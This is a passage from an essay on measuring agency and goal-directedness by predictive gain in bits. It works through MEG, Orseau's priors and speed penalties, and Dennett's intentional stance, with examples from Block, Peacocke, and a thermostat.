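3. Among all these policies, keep the one that best predicts what the system does.
4. Subtract the score of uniform guessing.

As a formula, this is

MEG(π) = max over *q* of E_π[ Σ ( ln *q*(action | situation) − ln(1/*n*) ) ],

where π is the system's policy, *q* is one of the policies from step 2 and *n* is the number of available actions. The sum runs over the system's decisions, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

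For a single decision, the policies from step 2 give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). The number β, called the rationality parameter, represents how reliably the system pursues the goal. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β rises the probability of the best action approaches 1. When β is above 0, serious mistakes are therefore rarer than minor ones. For a series of decisions, a computer works backwards from the last one to find the policy for each β. It then raises β if the real system achieves more utility than the policy would, and lowers it if the real system achieves less.

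### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a small grid. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on and heads towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese scores 1 and missing it scores −1, so the mouse's average utility is 0.6.

Other policies reach 0.6. For example, a mouse could always get the cheese when it is on the left and 60% of the time when it is on the right. But the most random policy that reaches 0.6 succeeds 80% of the time on both sides. The formula gives this policy when β is ln 2, because the two actions then have weights of 2 and 1/2, a ratio of four to one.

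The expected log probability of this prediction is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln(1/2) = −0.69 for uniform guessing. The mouse therefore scores 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, so going the wrong way one time in five lowers the score by almost three-quarters.

A system can be perfectly predictable and still score 0. A mouse that always turns right, for example, scores 0 because it gets the cheese half the time, and the most random policy with that success rate is to toss a coin.

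When the observer has only a record of behaviour, MacDermott and colleagues replace the average over the policy with an average over the record. This estimate is too high for short records because step 3 picks the β that fits the record best, although they call it unbiased. After a single trial, even a mouse that picks its direction by coin toss scores 0.69 nats, whichever way it goes. Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over error rates. Their formula would give the mouse's first move a probability of 1/2, which is no better than chance.

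### Rescaling, limits and avoidance

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the score. First, it doesn't change if we add a constant to all the utilities or multiply them by any number except zero. If we double the value of the cheese, β halves and the predictions stay the same. A simpler method would fix β at 1. Doubling the utilities would then raise the predicted chance of heading for the cheese from 88% to 98%, and a mouse that always headed there would look more goal-directed just because we used bigger numbers.

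The score also can't fall below 0 or exceed the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. A system reaches the upper limit if its policy is the only optimal one for the goal. If two of four possible moves are always tied for best, knowing the goal removes at most 1 of the 2 bits of uncertainty about each move.

Finally, a system scores 0 for any goal that its decisions can't affect. All policies then reach the same average utility, and the most random of them is uniform guessing. Every system therefore scores 0 in "doom", the environment in which McGregor and colleagues found every policy to be optimal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard raise a similar case, in which a mouse wanders around a grid with no cheese. They acknowledge in a footnote that the mouse scores 0, but add that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so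 every behaviour is equally directed at the cheese. That seems harmless if the score measures predictive gain, because ascribing the goal doesn't improve our predictions of any of these behaviours.

Oddly, the first property means that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 nats for the goal of getting it, because multiplying the utilities by −1 turns getting the cheese into avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's performance is an accident. They suggest making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random, but leave out the sign for simplicity. As with the robot that might want to avoid the depot, leaving it out matters little if we only want to predict the behaviour.

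### When nobody knows the goal

We might suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. If the mouse's utility can depend only on the cheese, there are effectively three such functions, in which the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese or doesn't care. For larger problems, they represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust the network and β together. This search may stop at a goal that scores higher than similar ones but not highest overall, so it gives a lower bound on the true score.

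The class of candidate goals must leave out goals about the system's own actions. Otherwise every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, because the class would include the trivial goal of taking exactly the actions that policy takes. MacDermott and colleagues exclude such goals by considering only goals about other variables, such as the mouse's position. They mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative. Without such a penalty, adding goals to the class can raise the score but never lower it.

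They also prove that if a system's actions today affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, its best score for goals about tomorrow is at least as high as its best score for goals about next week. In such cases, we don't have to look far into the future for evidence of a goal.

### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and its goal is the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent an extra square up. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

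In one experiment, they took optimal policies and made the goal region longer:

| Length of goal region | Score for the actual reward (nats) | Best score found for any goal about squares (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming at the goal. The last column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal fits that behavior even better. In the first row, the search found a score lower than the one for the actual reward, so it had probably missed the best utility function.

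In the other experiment, the agent acted at random with probability 0.1 or 0.5. At 0.1, the score for the actual reward was only 2.4 nats, while the best score for any goal was 26.1. At 0.5, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 seems large for so few random moves. The cliff may explain it, because policies that are as random as possible while still usually reaching the goal almost never make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas an agent that sometimes moves at random next to a cliff often does. To allow for these mistakes, β has to be so low that the observer can't predict much from the goal.

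### Bits per choice, per run or per maximum

These scores are totals for a whole run, so we can't compare CliffWorld's 37.8 nats with the 0.69 for the mouse's single choice. A faultless thermostat that switches the heating on or off scores 1 bit per decision for the goal of keeping the room at the right temperature, the maximum for a binary decision. A system that writes text by choosing among 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can score up to log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits per choice.

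Suppose that knowing a writer's goal narrows each choice to 10,000 equally likely tokens. This saves 3.3 bits per token, over three times the thermostat's score, even though the observer still has 13.3 bits of uncertainty about each token and none about what the thermostat will do. The table compares the writer and the thermostat with the 80% mouse and with the chess player that chooses among six good moves out of 32.

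| System | Run | Bits per choice | Total bits | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1,440 minutes | 1 | 1,440 | 1 |
| Mouse | 1 choice | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Chess player | 40 moves | 2.4 | 97 | 0.48 |
| Writer | 1,000 tokens | 3.3 | 3,322 | 0.2 |

The thermostat ranks third per choice, second in total and first as a share of the maximum, while the writer ranks first on the first two measures and last on the third. Totals favour systems with many options and long runs. They also depend on how finely we divide time. A thermostat that makes a decision every second scores 60 times as much per day as one that does so every minute, though the pattern of heating may be the same. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as an amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random, so the total doesn't measure how much of an agent a system is, and neither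 do the odds in the balloon experiments.

Dividing the score by its maximum removes the effect of run length. The result is 1 minus the ratio of the goal's log loss to the log loss of uniform guessing. Statisticians use an index of the same form to judge models of people's choices, and Bierlaire, in *Testing*, warns that there is "no absolute interpretation of its value."

The share also depends on what we count as one choice. Suppose a sentence is 20 tokens, or 100 characters, long, and someone who knows the writer's goal can encode it in 100 bits. Guessing uniformly among 100,000 possible tokens would take 332 bits, so the goal scores 70% of the maximum. Guessing uniformly among 100 possible characters would take 664 bits, so the goal scores 85%, even though the sentence and the prediction are the same. Researchers who compare language models face a related problem, because models divide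 text into tokens differently. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* lists scores per character and per byte among the attempted solutions. These make the models' losses comparable, but they don't determine what a uniform guess should choose among.

Even when we agree that a chess move is one choice, we have to decide which moves count as options. In an experiment in *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026), encoding games as plain text with a language model took 9.83 bits per move. Restricting the same model's predictions to legal moves reduced this to 6.55 bits. The whole saving of 3.28 bits came from the rules of chess, but an observer who used plain text as the baseline could wrongly credit it to the goal of winning. Choosing uniformly among 32 legal moves takes only 5 bits, so in a position with that many options, 6.55 bits would be worse than chance.

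*Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) also divides by the number of bits needed under uniform guessing, but unlike MEG, it first penalises theories for their flexibility. Suppose a theory of people's choices allows 4 of 16 possible outcomes and is right half the time, twice as often as we would expect by chance. In Cueva's code, a correct prediction takes about 2.25 bits, mainly to state which of the four outcomes occurred, and a wrong one takes 6.25. The average of 4.25 bits is more than the 4 bits needed to name one of 16 outcomes, so the theory does not compress the data. Cueva found a real example in theories of how people play a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game about cooperation. The best theory that only listed allowed outcomes had a better hit rate than chance but failed to compress the data, while versions that assigned probabilities to choices succeeded.

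### A rule as the rival

Even if we agree on units, chance is a weak baseline. We could treat the falling stone as choosing between up and down every hundredth of a second, with the goal of getting as low as possible. It would then score about 200 bits in two seconds, the maximum possible. Rajcic and Søgaard's imagined stone, which craves cheese but can't move, scores 0 because it has no alternatives. We have to decide which options a stone has before we can calculate its MEG score.

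We can change the rival by replacing the uniform probability 1/*n* in the formula with the probability that some rule *d* gives to the action:

gain over the rule = E_π[ Σ ( ln *q*(action | situation) − ln *d*(action | situation) ) ].

As in the earlier 100-minute log, the thermostat's two rules predict its behaviour as well as its goal does, so its gain falls from 1 bit per decision to 0. The mouse's gain also falls to 0, because "go to the side with the cheese, four times out of five" gives the same predictions as the goal. A goal replaced a long list of rules for the delivery robot, but it doesn't in a world this small.

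Knowing the chess player's goal may still improve predictions beyond what a rule of thumb provides. If the rule narrows the 32 legal moves to 12, including the six good ones, it provides 1.4 of the 2.4 bits, and the goal of winning adds the remaining 1 bit. A better rule would leave less for the goal to add. A ranking of systems by gain over a rule therefore depends on how good a rule we have found for each system, and it would be unfair to use a careful rule for the thermostat and a crude one for the chess player.

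### Ability, precision and new surroundings

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that MEG and other earlier measures don't separate a system's goal-directedness from its ability. They instead measure how fully a system uses the abilities it has:

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

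They applied this to language models by testing the necessary skills separately. The mouse example shows how the two measures differ. Suppose one mouse always follows its nose, but its nose is wrong one time in five. Another has a perfect nose but ignores it one time in five. Both reach the cheese 80% of the time, so both score 0.19 nats on MEG if the observer sees only the cheese and the mouse. On the new measure, the first scores 0.6/0.6 = 1 and the second 0.6/1 = 0.6. MEG can also distinguish them if the observer records what each mouse smells, because we can then predict the first mouse perfectly and its score rises to 0.69. So part of the objection is about which variables we include. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends heavily on this choice, and that it may be misleadingly low if we leave out the thing a system is aiming at.

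Rajcic and Søgaard ask how we could tell whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. CliffWorld has the same problem. When the goal region was four squares long, the narrower goal of reaching the nearest squares scored much higher than the reward the policy was optimal for. We can't tell from a record of the agent walking to those squares whether it would also have gone to the others. To find out, we would have to start it somewhere else or block its usual route.

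They also imagine two mice that choose where to go while each watches the other. Predicting either mouse from its goal then requires predicting the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. We could still score one mouse by treating the other's policy as fixed, but we would first have to know that policy.

Computing the score can be difficult for a single system too. The observer must be able to test different policies in the system's environment, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable in complex environments. Xu and Rivera faced a similar difficulty with their own measure and tried to avoid it by training a classifier. In a simulated taxi task, they trained 50 policies on goals that rewarded only a few states and 50 on goals with random rewards everywhere, and the classifier learned to distinguish the two groups.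 This method may require less computation, but it compares two kinds of goal rather than comparing a goal with chance.

A high score also applies only to the situations in which we measured it. Two policies that differ only in their first move may lead the system into different parts of its world and so get very different scores. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved limits on how well we can predict what an agent will do in new surroundings, even if we know its goal and it always does what it believes is best. In their example, a medical AI knows exactly how two treatments affect its current patients, and the observer has the same data. The AI must then treat patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by another drug. Two models of the world fit the data equally well. Under one, the first treatment has an average score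 of 0.2 and the second 0.8. Under the other, the first scores 0.8 and the second 0.4. The observer doesn't know which model the AI has learned, so can't rule out either choice. In other cases the observer can rule out some choices, and this is more likely if the new condition was already common among the original patients.

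## Whether the payoff is objective, and whether it is enough for agency

An observer with a complete physical description of a system and unlimited time to calculate could predict what it does without attributing goals to it. The philosopher Robert Nozick turned this into an objection to Dennett. He imagined Martians who find us as simple as clever engineers find thermostats. Dennett describes them as physicists who see Wall Street as a mass of particles. They can predict days ahead which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the Dow Jones average, without ever treating anyone as having beliefs. If a believer is whatever the intentional strategy predicts well, we seem to be believers only for observers with limits like our own.

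### Five hundred shares and a telephone call

Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They have still missed the pattern if they don't see that countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett compares them to someone who doesn't understand an engine because they don't realise that many different devices could serve as its spark plugs.

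It is hard to see how this would make the Martians' predictions any worse. Like someone who has the rule and the starting grid of the Game of Life, they already predict everything perfectly. They can also work out what would have happened if the broker had dialled with another finger, or in a million other variations, by rerunning the calculation from a slightly different starting point each time. They would still lack the one generalisation that covers all the variations, which is that the market responds in the same way to anything that counts as an order for 500 shares. That generalisation is far shorter than a list of a million results, but it adds an explanation, because it brings together episodes that are physically quite different, as Bennett required of intentional concepts.

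In his other reply, Dennett imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone, and the Earthling can tell from her words that the caller is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and picking up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle in a bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the whole journey, including the braking that prevents a crash at a junction five miles away. The Earthling's success without these calculations would look like magic to the Martian.

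Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes against an Earthling already treats one human as having beliefs. A member of his Oxford audience pointed out another flaw, which is that the Martian could include the Earthling in the calculation and so predict the Earthling's forecast word for word. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that such a poorly informed mechanism had produced a true sentence. So here, too, the Martian can predict everything and lacks only an explanation.

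The contest does show a gain in prediction if both observers have the same information. Suppose two people arrive with a bottle on one evening in a thousand, but on nine evenings in ten after a call like this one. When they do arrive, an observer who understood the call has a log loss of 0.15 bits, and one who ignored it has a log loss of about 10 bits. Any observer who knew only what the Earthling knew could make this gain of 9.8 bits, no matter how clever they were. But a Martian with unlimited time might make the same gain without mentioning beliefs, by considering every arrangement of particles consistent with the sounds in the kitchen and calculating how often each kind leads to a car in the drive. The intentional stance is therefore sure to help only an observer with limited information and limited computing power.

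### Reasoning back from an outcome

McGregor and Chrisley (2020) point out in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* that the contest also gives Dennett's Martian an odd handicap, since the Martian seems able to reason only forwards from the present. Such a Martian would be just as amazed by someone who looks at a rugged slope, sees nothing for a rock to get stuck on and predicts that the rock will cross a line painted halfway down. Nobody thinks the rock has beliefs, so the Martian's amazement can't distinguish believers from other things.

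McGregor and Chrisley imagine a scientist who understands physics but has no concept of beliefs or goals. She studies a small blob on a floor beneath two chutes. In each trial, a ball rolls down an irregular slope and drops out of one of the chutes within five seconds. In over 90% of trials, the blob ends up under that chute within the same five seconds, and it never exceeds a certain speed. She can therefore predict which half of the floor the blob will be in after three seconds, because it could not arrive in time from the other half. In a simplified version with probabilities, settings that usually send the ball left do so 99% of the time, and the blob ends up under the ball's chute in 90% of trials. The blob therefore goes left in at least 78% of trials with those settings. Someone who predicts this with a probability of 0.78 saves at least 0.24 bits per trial compared with tossing a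 coin.

So far she has ascribed something like a goal to the blob, but nothing like a belief. She then encloses the slope in a lead-lined box, which shuts just after the ball starts rolling, and uses a magnetic field to divert the ball to the other chute. As far as she knows, nothing inside the box can now affect the blob. She predicts that the blob will head for the chute the ball would normally have come from, as if it had a false belief about the ball.

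This way of reasoning is useful because the slope is so irregular. The release settings that lead to the left chute look like an arbitrary list of numbers, whereas the rule "the blob goes where the ball comes out" is short. If the ball always came out on the side it set off towards, a forward rule would be just as short, and the scientist wouldn't need to mention the outcome. The gain therefore depends partly on which patterns she can describe, and someone who saw a simple pattern in the release settings would gain nothing.

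McGregor and Chrisley also say Dennett's account is circular, because he defines the intentional stance in terms of beliefs and defines believers in terms of the intentional stance. They avoid the circle by starting from what the blob physically does.

Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, conceded that some unimaginably long list of physical conditions would have all the predictive power of any intentional description, but maintained that it would not explain what the description explains. Super-physicists could predict every instance of a simple regularity and see that it always held, yet have no idea why. This is a reasonable answer to Nozick, but it defends the intentional stance as a source of explanations, while the measures in bits assess only its predictions.

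### When a device can contain a planner

Orseau and colleagues encountered a formal version of Nozick's problem. Their general theory, unlike their grid-world experiments, allows any device that a computer could run and weights each one by the **universal prior**. This prior, which comes from Ray Solomonoff's work, gives a program *ℓ* bits long a weight of 2^−*ℓ*, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight does not depend on how long the program takes to run.

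Some of the programs on this list contain a planner. Suppose the planner is *c* bits long and a certain goal takes *ℓ* bits to state. Among the agent descriptions, the goal has a weight of 2^−*ℓ*, because Orseau and colleagues give every agent a planner for free. Among the devices, there is a program that consists of the planner followed by the goal. It makes the same predictions and has a weight of 2^−(*c* + *ℓ*). This is true of every goal, so the device mixture *D* is at least 2^−*c* times the agent mixture *A*, and

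log₂(*A*/*D*) ≤ *c*.

If the planner takes 40 bits, as we supposed for the delivery robot, the agent description can never lead by more than 40 bits, however long we watch. A 40-bit lead still gives odds of about a trillion to one, but it averages only 0.04 bits per decision over a thousand decisions, and a negligible amount over a million. In the balloon experiments, the agent description led by 49 bits on the path with a change of goal. Its lead could not have exceeded 40 bits if the devices had included a 40-bit planner that allowed for such changes.

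The agent description leads only because the planner is counted against devices but not against agents. If it were counted against both, the lead would disappear. An observer with unlimited computing power, like the Martians, would make the same forecasts whether they called the system an agent or a device that plans.

A similar cap applies in the other direction if goals also get the universal prior. With a few extra bits, we can turn any deterministic program into the trivial goal of doing what that program does. If this takes 10 bits, the device description can lead by little more than 10 bits, even for a triangle that just follows walls, so the observer could never be very confident that anything was a device.

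#### Charging for time

Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest the **speed prior**, introduced by Jürgen Schmidhuber, which also gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. A simple version could divide each program's weight by the number of steps it takes, so that every doubling of the running time adds a penalty of 1 bit. Looking 20 moves ahead in chess, with 32 options at each move, means examining 32²⁰ or 2¹⁰⁰ lines of play. A device that did this would be penalized about 100 bits for time and 40 for the length of its planner. The agent description could then lead by about 140 bits.

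Counting computing time for devices but not for agents creates a new problem. Imagine a light that flashes according to a 60-bit program that takes about a billion (2³⁰) steps to run. Describing it as a device takes 90 bits, 60 for the program and 30 for the computing time. But we could also describe the light as an agent whose goal is to flash as the program dictates. If stating this goal takes 70 bits and the agent's computing adds nothing, the agent description takes 20 fewer bits, which favors it by about a million to one. Anything that takes long enough to compute would then look like an agent.

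To correct for this, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing goals more heavily, for example by giving a goal of *ℓ* bits a weight of 2^−2*ℓ* instead of 2^−*ℓ*, which doubles the penalty in bits. The table compares the light with the chess player, assuming that the goal of winning at chess takes 50 bits to state.

| System | Device cost | Agent cost | Agent cost with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
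| Slowly computed light | 60 + 30 = 90 | 70 | 140 |
| Chess player | 50 + 40 + 100 = 190 | 50 | 100 |

With the correction, the light counts as a device and the chess player still counts as an agent. But Orseau and colleagues offer the factor of two only as an example. If we multiplied the number of bits for each goal by 1.2 instead, describing the light as an agent would take 84 bits, and it would count as one again.

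It may be reasonable not to count the planner against the agent description if the observer already has one, as a chess player does. But then the score depends on the observer as well as the system. Orseau and colleagues mention that the prior could reflect an observer's computing limits and background knowledge. Two people who chose the same prior and watched the same behaviour would have to get the same odds, whatever their own abilities.

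### Agency relative to a frame

An observer has to make other choices before calculating anything. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* starts from a common definition of agency with four conditions and argues that whether a system meets each of them depends on a choice:

- An agent has a boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we could count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
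- An agent is the source of its actions. Whether a causal model identifies something as the source can depend on which variables we put in the model.
- An agent has a goal. But we can say that even a broken thermostat, which always gives the setting 20°, has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°.
- An agent adapts to its inputs. A fixed policy produces different actions for different inputs, but it always responds to the same input in the same way, so we could call it adaptive or not.

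The paper calls a set of such choices a reference frame and describes the choices as arbitrary. It suggests making them less arbitrary by formalising Dennett's idea and choosing the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. This would give us a reason to reject the broken thermostat's goal, since "it always says 20°" predicts just as well. But comparing the predictive power of two frames requires choosing a rival description, a record of behaviour and a limit on computing, so the result still depends on the observer's choices.

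Something can depend on a frame and still be objective. A train may be moving at 100 km/h relative to the platform and at 20 km/h relative to another train, and neither speed is more real than the other. Likewise, the mouse that always follows an unreliable nose scores 0.19 nats if we record only the cheese and 0.69 if we also record what it smells. Physics has rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* offers no such rules for agency and leaves even a mathematical definition of a frame to future work. Until we have such rules, we can compare two systems only by measuring both in the same frame.

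### Two readings of Ella

Two observers can choose the same frame and still disagree about what someone believes. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who earlier bet on patterns of dots, predicting what a woman called Ella will do. They broadly agree about her beliefs and desires but differ on some details. Sometimes they make the same prediction and are both right or both wrong. At other times their predictions differ and one of them is right, but neither can find a pattern in these results that would help him improve his interpretation.

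In Dennett's most dramatic case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. In Dennett's view, even if Brown turns out to be right, that doesn't show he knew what she really believed and wanted. Jones can attribute his failure to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. The evidence would certainly favour Brown in the last moments before she acted. But to foresee her decision any earlier, the two men would have had to drop the intentional stance and examine details that both had chosen to ignore.

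Suppose, for example, that Brown and Jones each make 100 yes-or-no forecasts. Both are right 70 times, both are wrong 10 times, and each is right 10 times when the other is wrong. Each is therefore right 80% of the time and saves about 28 bits compared with tossing a coin. The forecast about Ella's death matters far more to us than the one about her dinner, but it gets no extra weight in this total. If both men always give their forecasts a probability of 0.8, each disagreement is worth 2 bits to the one who is right.

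The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this understates the difference, because Brown and Jones make different predictions. He concludes that there could be two equally real patterns in Ella's behaviour, and no deeper fact about which one captures her real beliefs. An observer would have to choose between them on practical grounds.

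A third observer could do better than either Brown or Jones by combining their forecasts. She would give a probability of 7/8 to anything they agreed on and 1/2 to either side of a disagreement, which would save about 37 bits. But she would have to state both interpretations, and stating the second would almost certainly take more than the extra 9 bits she saves. Although her method would give the shortest description over a long enough record, she couldn't use it to decide which beliefs to ascribe to Ella where Brown and Jones differ.

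The size of the payoff is therefore objective in a way that the individual beliefs may not be. Anyone who checks the record will find that both interpretations save 28 bits over a coin toss. Dennett defines someone's beliefs as those in the most predictive interpretation, so a tie leaves unsettled only the beliefs on which the best interpretations differ. In 1981 he had said that radically different interpretations with equal support were a negligible problem in practice for systems as complex as human beings. He cited John McCarthy's analogy with a coded message, which is less likely to have two unrelated solutions the longer it is. Ella's case is consistent with this, because Brown's and Jones's interpretations are similar in outline.

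### A machine that looks up its replies

Even if everyone agrees on how well the intentional stance predicts a system, the system might not be an agent. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply. His argument is about intelligence, but it is also a problem for any definition of agency based only on behaviour.

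Block starts with the enormous but finite set of strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour. A large team of programmers picks out those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, and stores them in a machine. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine does the same with conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It always gives a sensible reply, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and credits all the intelligence in its replies to the programmers.

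For an hour, we could predict the machine about as well as we could predict Aunt Bertha, by asking what she believes and wants. The intentional description is also far shorter than the table, which would need replies for 10⁶⁰ different conversations if a person could say any of 1,000 things at each of 20 turns. We couldn't distinguish the machine from Aunt Bertha by any of the measures of predictive payoff unless the conversation ran past the hour, and Block says that programmers could in principle build a similar machine for a test of any length.

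Block claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies isn't intelligent, and that we can't always tell from a system's behaviour whether it works that way. He would still count Martians as intelligent even if their minds processed information quite differently from ours.

Dennett argued in 1981 that his test is less shallow than it looks, because a system can be richly predictable from the intentional stance only if its internal structure meets severe constraints. When engineers try to build systems with more versatile behaviour, they run into a combinatorial explosion. Adding 10% more inputs, or 10% more words to recognise, tends to make the system orders of magnitude more complex. Lengthening the conversations in Block's table by 10%, from 20 turns to 22, makes the table a million times bigger, and the original 10⁶⁰ conversations already outnumber the Earth's roughly 10⁵⁰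 atoms. A brain is compact and fast, and it can keep learning new words and skills, so Dennett infers that it must rely on some general principles for representing the world. He thinks these probably resemble a language, but isn't certain.

So if something in the real world talks like Aunt Bertha, we can be confident that it isn't using Block's table. But Block only needs such a machine to be logically possible, and this doesn't rule that out. In *Get Real*, Dennett refuses to worry about cases that are merely logically possible. He imagines asking physicists whether they would call something a magnet if it attracted iron but lacked the internal structure of a magnet. They would reply that if they ever found such a thing, they would have much more important things to worry about than its name.

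Dennett also denies that looking up an answer is a sign of mindlessness. A navigator who finds his position from a book of tables sensibly relies on calculations done in advance. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake at night preparing witty replies for every occasion, the replies would still have been his. In our world, clever replies must come from somebody's intelligent work, so a good conversation with Block's machine would be evidence of an intelligent agent. We might not be able to tell who that agent was by inspecting the machine.

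This is close to Block's own view that the intelligence belongs to the programmers, but Block and Dennett still disagree about what a definition has to achieve. Dennett had said that being a believer is just being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. That seems false as a claim about every conceivable system, because Block's machine would pass this test even though its makers did all the thinking. But the machine is little reason to distrust the test for systems that could actually exist.

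### A body controlled by radio

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a similar case. A body that looks human has no brain. It sends everything it sees and hears by radio to a computer on Mars, which sends back instructions for moving the body's limbs. The computer has a vast list of what a typical human being with a given history would do in each situation. We could predict what the body will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, as we would with anyone else, but it seems wrong to say that the body has them.

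Predictive payoff can account for part of this if we specify the system's boundary. If the system is only the body, its inputs include the radio signals, and the rule "it moves as the signals direct" predicts every movement, so ascribing a goal to the body adds 0 bits. If the system is the body and the computer together, its inputs are just what the body sees and hears. No similarly short rule predicts its movements from those inputs, so ascribing goals and beliefs to the whole system may greatly improve our predictions.

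Redrawing the boundary is enough if a person is at the other end of the signals. Block makes this point about a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because it relays the answers of somebody who hears the questions. But Peacocke's computer works from a stored list, so the whole system is much like Block's machine with arms and legs added. The people who wrote the list never learn what the body encounters, and we can't include them just by following the signals.

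### An agent that never moves

Something can also have goals that don't help us predict its behaviour. For example, an animal whose only defence is to keep still might live where a predator is nearly always overhead. At each moment it could move in any of four directions or stay where it is, and it stays. Ascribing the goal of survival to it saves the maximum of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, each time compared with chance, but nothing compared with the rule "it never moves". A lectern would get the same two scores if we gave it the same five options.

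If the predator left, the animal would go to look for food and the lectern would not. An observer who knew the animal's whole policy could therefore predict it better from its goals than from the rule that it never moves. Someone with only a record of its behaviour might have to wait a long time to learn this. Suppose the predator leaves for one hour in a thousand, and an observer who relies on the rule gives a probability of 0.999 to the animal staying still each hour. The observer loses about 11 bits per thousand hours, nearly all of them in the hour when the animal moves. If the goal takes 30 bits more to state than the rule, the predator will have to leave about three times before the goal's better predictions make up the difference. An experimenter could speed this up by driving the predator away. But a slightly longer rule, "still when the predator is there, otherwise feeding", might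 then predict the animal just as well as its goal.

Suppose that keeping still is the animal's best action whatever happens. Its policy is then the same as the lectern's, and we can't tell them apart by experimenting on its inputs. Dennett considers a similar case in a footnote, where he wonders whether there might be intelligent beings with no use for communicating, predicting or observing. He allows that such "marvelous, nifty, invulnerable entities" might exist but can't see what would lead us to call them intelligent.

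That is a good reason not to assume that such beings are intelligent, but it doesn't show that they aren't. Block points out that completely paralysed people can be intelligent even though they do nothing intelligent. A machine could also be intelligent but never act intelligently because its makers had programmed it to believe that doing so was against its interests. He distinguishes a disposition to act intelligently, which these people and this machine lack, from a capacity to do so, which they have. They would act intelligently if something inside them were different, for example if the machine stopped believing that acting intelligently was against its interests.

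If we accept these cases, something can be an agent even if calling it one doesn't help us predict what it does. To find out whether the motionless animal is an agent, we would have to look inside it. If we could watch its brain weigh hunger against the danger of moving, knowing its goals might help us predict that brain activity, though never the animal's movements.

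## Thermostats and bacteria

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case between devices and agents. They state its rule as "if temperature is below the command, start heating" and its goal as "make sure the temperature is close to the command".

We can describe a thermostat by its rule or by its goal, and both descriptions have to include the setting, which takes 5 bits if the dial has 32 positions. The rule must also specify whether the thermostat switches on below or above the setting, which takes 1 more bit. The goal leaves this out, but to predict the thermostat from its goal, we must know whether it controls a heater or a cooler, which also takes 1 bit. An observer who already has a planner and can see that the device is a heater saves 1 bit by using the goal. If we count even 2 bits for the planner, the rule is shorter.

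Treating a thermostat as too clever a planner also makes predictions worse. A radiator stays hot for several minutes after the boiler stops, so the boiler should stop early to keep a room near 20°C. A simple thermostat stops the boiler only when the reading reaches 20°C, so the room overshoots. Someone who assumes that the thermostat pursues its goal with a full understanding of radiators will get those minutes wrong in every heating cycle. To correct this, they would have to add ignorance of radiators to their description, which makes it longer than the thermostat's rule.

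### A thermostat with eyes and ears

Dennett playfully grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, that the boiler is on, and that it should turn on the boiler if it wants the room warmer. He then takes most of this back, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. At most it can believe that some A is too F or too G, and that to make A more F it should do K. Its beliefs are about a particular boiler only because someone connected it to that boiler. The same mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to a different sensor and switch.

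None of this affects how well we can predict when the switch will close, since "A is too G" works as well as "the room is too hot". Dennett is asking what the thermostat's beliefs are about, and we can't determine that by measuring the improvement in prediction in bits.

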